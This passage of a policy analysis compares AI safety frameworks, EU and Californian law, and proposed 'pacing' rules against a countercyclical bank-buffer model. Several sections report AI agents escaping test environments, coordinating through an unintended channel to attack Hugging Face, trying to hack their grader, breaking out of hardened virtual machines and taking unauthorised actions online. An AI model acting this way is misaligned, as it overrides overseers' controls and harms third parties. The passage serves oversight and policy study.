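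The tests of whether a model can evade monitors come closest to a direct link with harm, because a model that can avoid detection removes one of the safeguards an authority would rely on. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes a related case for testing what agents do with their access, which can't be inferred from how well they predict text. Loss could still be an early signal, because developers know it before reinforcement learning begins. An unusually low value could prompt an authority to book testers before the model is finished.

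### A capability gap calculated like the credit gap

Epoch's published scores can be used to try the Basel method on AI. The calculation below fits a straight line through the scores of record-setting models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 up to a given date. The gap is the latest record minus the line's value on that date. The calculation uses a straight line instead of the Basel filter because there are so few data points.

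A second straight line converts the gap into a safeguard level. Suppose a gap of 1 point or less requires no extra independent testing and a gap of 6 points or more requires 1,000 extra hours. Between these invented thresholds, the requirement is 200 × (gap − 1) hours. The table rounds the hours to the nearest ten.

| Date and record-setting model | Score | Trend | Gap | Extra test hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
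| 20 June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 128.68 | 1.32 | 60 |
| 12 September 2024, o1-mini | 136.64 | 131.84 | 4.80 | 760 |
| 17 December 2024, o1 | 142.67 | 136.74 | 5.93 | 990 |
| 7 August 2025, GPT-5 | 150.00 | 148.16 | 1.84 | 170 |
| 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 161.05 | 1.43 | 90 |

The requirement jumps in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It rises only once the models are out, so it gives no warning of them. By August 2025 the requirement has dropped by more than 80%, although the best model is over seven points more capable than in December. It drops because the trend has caught up with the faster pace.

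The result also depends on where the trend begins. GPT-4's record stood for almost a year, so the early part of the line is nearly flat.

| Date | Start of trend | Gap | Extra test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | March 2023 | 5.93 | 990 |
| 17 December 2024 | February 2024 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 9 June 2026 | March 2023 | 1.43 | 90 |
| 9 June 2026 | September 2024 | 0.53 | 0 |

Leaving out GPT-4 cuts the requirement for December 2024 from almost the maximum to zero. An analyst could reasonably start with GPT-4, because it was the first model of its class, or start when several companies were competing at the frontier.

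Adding later data also changes the estimated gap, as it does for the credit gap. With every record up to June 2026 included, the line from March 2023 puts the December 2024 gap at only 1.74 points, or about 150 extra hours. The calculation also makes the method look slightly better than it would have been in practice, because it uses scores from Epoch's September 2026 version. An authority acting at the time would have had earlier and less complete scores.

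A steady rise in the best score produces no gap, however fast it is. If the score rises by exactly 14 points a year, every record lies on the trend line, and the requirement is still zero after three years, when the score has risen 42 points.

One remedy is to stop re-estimating the trend. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Extending Epoch's line for those earlier models to June 2026 gives about 144. Fable 5 is nearly 19 points above that, which puts the requirement at its maximum. But with progress at more than twice the old rate, the gap keeps widening and the safeguards never loosen, so the scheme becomes a fixed strict rule.

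### Signs of a more intense race

Release dates are public, so the time between releases is the easiest race measure to calculate. In Epoch's data, new records came every 58 days on average between February and December 2024, every 51 days in the following year, and every 45 days from then until June 2026. This suggests a faster race, but the trend depends on what counts as a release. Two of the 2025 records came from o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, enhanced versions of models that OpenAI had already released, and each raised the record by less than half a point. Without them, the 2025 average is 72 days.

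Frequent changes of leader could also indicate a close race. Globaia counts 12 times when the record passed from one company to another. Epoch's list up to June 2026 contains nine, so three more may have followed within a few months. But the two versions differ by about four points on GPT-4, so their counts may not match exactly.

The gap between the leader and its nearest rival more closely matches what the race models describe, since Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader cuts safety when a rival is close behind. The table uses Epoch's scores and converts points into months at a rate of 14 points a year.

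| Date | Leader | Nearest other company | Lead in points | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI, 142.7 | Google, 135.2 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI, 150.0 | xAI, 146.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, 162.5 | OpenAI, 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

On these dates, the race indicator and the capability gap give opposite signals. The lead shrinks from six months to three weeks, while the extra test hours fall from 990 to 90. An authority that averaged the two indicators might see no change.

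The last lead is also too small to measure reliably, because the 90% ranges for the two companies' models overlap almost completely. And public scores omit unreleased models. The lowest losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published are from internal systems, so a company may be well ahead, or know that it is behind, before outsiders can tell.

Testing time is most directly connected to careless development, but developers don't publish it in a comparable form. It is also hard to define, because one developer might start counting when training ends while another tests unfinished versions throughout. A developer could keep an eight-week test period but cut the team from 20 people to five, which at 35 hours a week would reduce the work from 5,600 hours to 1,400. Better automated tests, however, could make a shorter period safe.

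Auditors could record the hours of testing, the number of serious flaws found and the time allowed to fix them. It would be a useful warning sign if a developer released a model while testers were still finding serious flaws as fast as before. This would be harder to fake than a calendar date, but auditors would need the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic.

### How widely people depend on the same systems

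A measure of deployment breadth should capture how many important activities would fail together. The number of users is a poor measure of this because a person who uses three chatbots is counted three times, and 100 million people asking for recipes create less exposure than a few thousand companies whose agents can move money.

Suppose four AI models each run the systems in a quarter of a country's hospitals. The chance that two randomly chosen hospitals depend on the same model is 4 × 0.25² = 25%. If one model instead runs 70% of hospitals and the others 10% each, the chance is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52%. The number of hospitals using AI hasn't changed, but a single flaw can now affect far more of them. To calculate this chance, an authority would have to find out which model each product uses, since four medical software companies may all rent the same one.

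The computing capacity available to run agents shows how much AI systems could do at once. It may give some early warning, because companies order chips well before they use them. But chip counts miss gains from software. If new software halves the computing power each agent needs, a data centre that could run one million agents can run two million with the same chips. Capacity also doesn't measure what the agents are allowed to do. A thousand agents that can change live banking systems may matter more than a million that summarise documents.

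Developers can see more of this than outsiders can. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power, and gives a first set of figures. The oversight measure is especially relevant because an increase in agents is less worrying if people can still check and stop them. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify its figures. Other developers would have to use the same definitions before an authority could add their figures together.

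Incident reports measure harm more directly, but the number of reports depends on how hard people look. Suppose 400 serious incidents occur in one year and companies detect 10% of them. The next year 300 occur, but better monitoring detects 30%. Reports rise from 40 to 90 even though fewer incidents occurred. If reports trigger tighter safeguards, companies also have a reason to look less carefully. An authority could reduce both problems by auditing a random sample of agents' work at every developer and calculating incidents per million hours of activity.

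### No catastrophes to test against

The main weakness of all these indicators is that there have been no AI catastrophes to test them against. That absence is weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 50% a year, there would be a one in eight chance of three years in a row without one.

An authority could test its indicators on smaller, more frequent failures, such as agents evading their monitors or serious flaws found after release. If releases made during close races had twice as many such flaws, this would be good evidence that the race measure tracks careless testing. It would not show that the same threshold predicts a catastrophe, which might come from a kind of failure that has never happened on a small scale.

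The authority would have to choose its indicator, start date and definition of failure before looking at the results. Only 18 models set records between March 2023 and June 2026, so an analyst who made these choices afterwards could find a trend to support almost any threshold.

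## What present AI rules do when competitive pressure rises

Frontier AI developers work under their own published policies, European and Californian law, and a voluntary agreement with the White House. Most of these rules tie safeguards to what a single model can do, so they stay the same when competition intensifies. The developers' own policies do take rivals' conduct into account, but mostly by letting a developer loosen its safeguards when others are careless.

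### From a capability to a safeguard

In a safety framework, a developer describes dangerous abilities in advance, tests new models for them and sets out the protections each ability requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For models past this threshold, Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. It also limits who may bypass the classifiers, pays outsiders who find ways around them and guards against theft of the model.

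Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to a buffer indicator. Anthropic reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. If a normal year of progress equals a ninefold increase in effective compute, two years of progress in one year equals an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

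The baseline for this comparison is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. Unlike the trend behind the credit-to-GDP gap, it therefore doesn't drift upwards in a long boom. But the July 2026 version clarifies that a constant or slowing overall pace does not count, however much AI contributes. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, the threshold would not be met, even though people might be doing far less of the work.

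According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic determined in November 2026, based on expected future models, that it had met the threshold. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm easier, for instance by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens a new route to such harm, which requires safeguards during development as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 revision, notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical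 capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It uses early-warning tests to spot a model approaching one, then applies security measures and reviews a written safety case before general release.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind may do when rivals are careless

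A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals release risky models without them. OpenAI added one in 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first have to

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
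- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly lowering its safeguards, but they don't set a minimum level. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 4. The last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 5, and then to 3 if the rival dropped to 2.

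The third condition should stop this if OpenAI applies it strictly. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it meets the condition, which covers only the risk added by its own adjustment. If five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, and each considers one point too little to matter, the total still rises by about five points. Fortune (2025) reported that critics including Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, attacked the updated framework when it appeared.

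The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took a similar position. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless every relevant developer adopted them. Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. This is vaguer than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require a particular event, such as a rival's release.

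### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's original policy went further than either of these. The company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

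Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now gives two lists of measures for each threshold: those it plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and those the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic tries to promote the second list but does not promise to follow it if other companies do not.

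For the most dangerous models, for example, the industry list calls for security against theft at roughly Security Level 4 on a RAND scale, enough to stop most attacks by leading state hacking groups. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), this level is now a recommendation, but Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place. The rewrite therefore weakened promises about future models more than the safeguards on existing ones.

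A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government. Version 3 moved dependence on rivals from an exception to the main structure of the policy. A comment in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", though the footnote meant the old policy was not completely unconditional.

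The current version includes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two cover "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold, and the third covers any safeguard. The table adds the case they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
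| All competitors with such models, now or soon, have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | Nothing specific |

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the missing case the most likely one. It is also the case in which a countercyclical rule would tighten. In public test scores, Anthropic led OpenAI by less than a month in June 2026. If a significant lead meant three months, the first commitment would not have applied. A company with the same policy and the six-month lead that OpenAI had in December 2024 would have had to delay a highly capable model until it could show that the risk was contained. The obligation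 is therefore strongest when competition is weak and lapses when rivals catch up.

Anthropic can still choose to be stricter. It clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

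One procedure does become stricter under competitive pressure. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve Anthropic's risk reports. If they conclude that AI systems like Anthropic's pose a high risk, but want to go ahead largely because rivals' models pose it anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. These steps make it harder to justify going ahead by pointing to rivals, but they don't require any additional safeguard.

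### Does restraint by one developer help?

The developers mainly argue that total risk depends on what every developer does. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a refusal prevents little harm. Anthropic adds that if careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

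An example shows when this argument works. Suppose a developer's agents do 20 million tasks a month. They cause one serious error per million tasks with strict safeguards, two with moderate safeguards and three with weak ones. All the developer's rivals have weak safeguards, and customers who leave the developer take their tasks to those rivals.

| Developer's safeguards | Customers who leave | Errors from its own agents | Errors from tasks that moved | Total |
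|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Moderate | None | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Strict | Half | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Strict | Three quarters | 5 | 45 | 50 |

If strict safeguards drive away more than half the customers, moderate ones do more good. But fully matching the rivals is the worst choice in the table, so the argument supports a limited loosening of safeguards at most. The argument is also weaker for accidents inside a company than for misuse, because a rival's carelessness does not make a developer's own agent any more likely to sabotage the developer's security.

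The calculation also treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed. If one developer's weaker safeguards give the others a reason to weaken theirs further, a step that looked harmless can lead to more errors everywhere. Such clauses are therefore procyclical, because safeguards weaken across the sector just when the race models predict that developers will already be cutting them.

Clauses that require a developer to match rivals can also raise safeguards. If Google DeepMind introduced a cheap and much better way to monitor agents, Anthropic would have to try to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes this upward pressure is strong. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and it concerns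 practices that help with recruitment, so safeguards that slow a release or lose customers may not spread the same way.

Another advantage of a firm commitment is that it binds a company before the pressure arrives. thezvi argues that this is what made Anthropic's earlier safety levels valuable to outsiders, because the company would have had to keep its promise or admit breaking it. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to make a "strong argument" for safety and decides for itself whether the argument is strong enough. In a second article on the new policy, thezvi nevertheless considers it more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later.

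### The European Union's threshold

A law could solve the developers' problem by binding all of them. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate and adversarially test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

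The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can try to show that its model doesn't belong there despite exceeding that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's abilities, its autonomy and its number of users. Under one criterion, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. This criterion measures how widely a single model is deployed, so four models with 9,000 business users each could share the same flaw without any of them reaching 10,000.

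The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. It has this power to keep the threshold in line with technical progress, such as more efficient algorithms. Competition between developers is not one of the stated reasons for using it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to a change, and can extend this by another three. At the pace METR measured, time horizons more than double in six months, so even a fast revision may lag behind the technology.

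A fixed compute threshold can be mildly countercyclical. Suppose three of this year's ten leading models exceed it, and growing compute budgets would push six of next year's ten above it. The law would then cover more models as the boom continued. If the Commission doubled the threshold because models had become larger, the law might again cover only three. More efficient training reduces coverage, because equally capable models need less compute.

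The Act's basic definition raises a similar problem because it counts capabilities as "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. If regulators compare every model with the newest ones, an older model could leave the category because its rivals had improved, much as Model X would leave the top tier in Mehta's design. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, also object to treating systemic risk mainly as a property of single advanced models. They argue that AI regulators should consider several models failing together, just as research on finance has focused on how institutions interact. A small model that many power companies rely on could pose a greater systemic risk than a much larger one with few users.

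The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories decide in advance which levels of systemic risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within those levels. They also gather information from outside the company, such as market analyses of other models' capabilities and forecasts of algorithmic progress. This is the closest the European rules come to monitoring the sector, but each provider uses the information to assess its own model, and no sector-wide figure automatically raises the standard for everyone. Competition could also influence how much risk signatories accept, since they write their own criteria.

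### California's law and the White House Accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Based on Kaplan's disclosure, most Claude models released in 2026 appear to fall outside this definition.

Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

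The law leaves the content of the safeguards largely to the developer. If a framework includes a competitor clause, a developer that uses the clause as written is still following its framework. The developer can also weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes a retreat public but does little to prevent one. It may even discourage firm promises, because a company can break the law by breaking them. thezvi raises the possibility that Anthropic calls its new safety plans "goals" partly for this reason.

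OpenAI keeps its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its main policy. The framework covers risks under both Californian and European rules. It applies to models released outside the company and in some cases to internal ones, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the six companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026 agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the administration was considering making the framework binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

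Because the accord covers six large companies, it could limit the advantage one of them gains by doing less safety work. But the reported commitments don't become stricter as competition grows. An auditor may find that a company has cut its testing time, yet the commitments set no minimum.

Amodei has proposed legislation that would go further by combining risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies with speed limits on AI that improves itself and measures to pace frontier development. A common speed limit would apply to the whole sector, which none of the present safety frameworks can do. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

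### What financial-stability bodies have asked for

The authorities that oversee bank buffers have started to consider frontier AI, but mainly as a threat to finance. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) note that financial regulation does not reach AI itself and recommend adjusting the rules for its users. Banks might need more capital against cyberattacks and more cash against faster withdrawals, and a supervisor could demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI carelessly.

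The advisers also want wider use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price crosses a preset limit. These work much like an automatic AI trigger and can have a similar side effect. Research cited in the report found that prices become much more volatile as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely, so the advisers want authorities to allow for this instability. They also want authorities to avoid driving trading to other countries.

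In an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey called on authorities to support the safe and responsible release of AI models worldwide (FSB, 2026). Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among 24 countries and jurisdictions. He wrote that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage the development and release of advanced models (quoted in The National, 2026).

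His most immediate concern was hacking. He asked financial firms to prepare for failures at several companies at once, partly by making sure they could rebuild critical systems from scratch. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that the European Central Bank had already given euro area banks until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with new AI models.

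Bailey also warned that investors' borrowing and optimism about AI could make a fall in share prices worse. The existing bank buffer could help with that danger if banks were exposed to the losses, but it would not make AI models safer. Neither he nor the European advisers proposed a buffer for AI developers.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Safeguard | Who decides | Direction under competitive pressure |
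|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Capability thresholds | Protection against misuse, theft and sabotage; risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and trust if rivals' risk is a major reason to proceed | Can loosen, with stricter approval |
| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release or during development | Company leadership | Can loosen, under four conditions |
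| Google DeepMind's framework | Critical Capability Levels | Security measures and safety cases | Company leadership | Can loosen |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10²⁵ FLOP or designation | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Providers, under the Commission's supervision | Legal duties unchanged |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Published framework and reports | Developer writes the framework, state enforces it | Depends on the developer's framework |
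| White House Accord | Company signs | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Companies, with outside auditors | Unchanged |

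## Cases in which AI developers or governments held back

No current rule requires developers to slow down when the whole AI sector becomes riskier. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House still held back models or training several times, usually after an accident or a worrying test result. These events also led to proposals for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

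### Mythos, Fable and the June shutdown

Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* recounts that in April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and said it was too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic let only selected organisations use it, to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. An AI buffer should respond to this kind of capability jump, and Anthropic acted before outsiders could measure it.

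On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had eased the restriction after two months because it had new safeguards, even though progress had not slowed.

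Three days later, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that the White House used national security powers to bar foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, so the company had to switch the models off for everyone. Some accounts, such as *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), say that the US government shut Fable 5 down, but the government's order was narrower than that.

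The government said it was concerned about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that someone had posted online on 10 June. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, and sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate. On 16 June the models were still off, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among companies that worked with them. By September, Vonk was using a successor, Fable 5.1.

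The episode shows that a government can restrict a model within two days of a warning. But Anthropic had no published threshold from which it could tell in advance what would trigger a ban or end it. The shutdown also had a downside for safety, because security teams lost a tool for finding and fixing flaws.

### Escaped agents and the August pauses

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Vonk's summary of the investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that nobody meant them to have, and 700 joined the attack. They were also trying to hack the program that graded their work.

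On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of good behaviour. Other research could restart only after checks on each job. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

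OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule makes pausing the default, much like an AI law under which safeguards tighten unless officials vote to block the change.

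On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had already paused some training.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and stopped outside hacking tests of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents behind this decision. In three cases, Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside testing company had misconfigured its test environment. In a fourth, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

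According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before these incidents. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. This is one of the few cases in which a developer set a test in advance for when restrictions would end.

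Anthropic's training pause probably overlapped with the statement that no pause was needed. Outsiders would have concluded in mid-August that Anthropic had not paused, and two weeks later that it had.

### OpenAI's September pause

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also expected to have to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

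Reports differ on what triggered the pause. Condon says it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. Both could have contributed. If Reuters is right, the isolation measures that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

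A few days later, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI resumed training on 23 October, about four weeks after the pause began. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company built offline training environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI used the pause to make a specific improvement, but outsiders have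 to rely mainly on its own account of how well the new barriers work.

### Anthropic's November delays

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-specified tasks. Unlike the year's earlier signals, this signal concerned the speed of progress, so it came closest to being a buffer indicator.

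Twenty days later, Amodei announced several restrictions, which some news reports ran together:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, with no fixed end date.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.
- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks.
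- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to training. Anthropic wants the time to protect the next model against theft and improve its alignment, and may extend the delay in January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passages on the first two steps but wrongly applies the six weeks to the model's public release.

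It isn't clear that the threshold caused any of these steps. Under Anthropic's policy, its firmest commitments above the threshold depend on what competitors do. Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

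Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Investors didn't seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This doesn't prove that delay has no commercial downside, since the same essay called for laws that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

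### The pacing proposals

An open letter in late July, *Pacing the Frontier*, brought the idea of pacing to the public. In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing frontier AI if necessary, but they did not propose a particular pace. Nolan reports that Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

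In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The next day, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's actions.

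Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once. The agreement between companies is harder, because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. Vonk notes that the agreement would need a government waiver.

Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so he believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

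His November essay turned the plan into principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine the model, and the government could block training, internal use or release. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later ones. The law would also block models that reached certain capability thresholds without corresponding gains in safety.

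### A fixed wait and a varying one

Anthropic's wait is 14 days regardless of the pace of progress, whereas a countercyclical buffer would change with conditions across the sector. For example, a law could base the wait on how much the best score by any company on Epoch's capability index had risen in the past six months. The wait might be 14 days for a rise of up to 5 points, plus 7.6 days for each additional point, reaching a maximum of 90 days at 15 points.

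| Rise in the best score over six months | Fixed wait | Varying wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 14 days | 14 days |
| 7 points | 14 days | 29 days |
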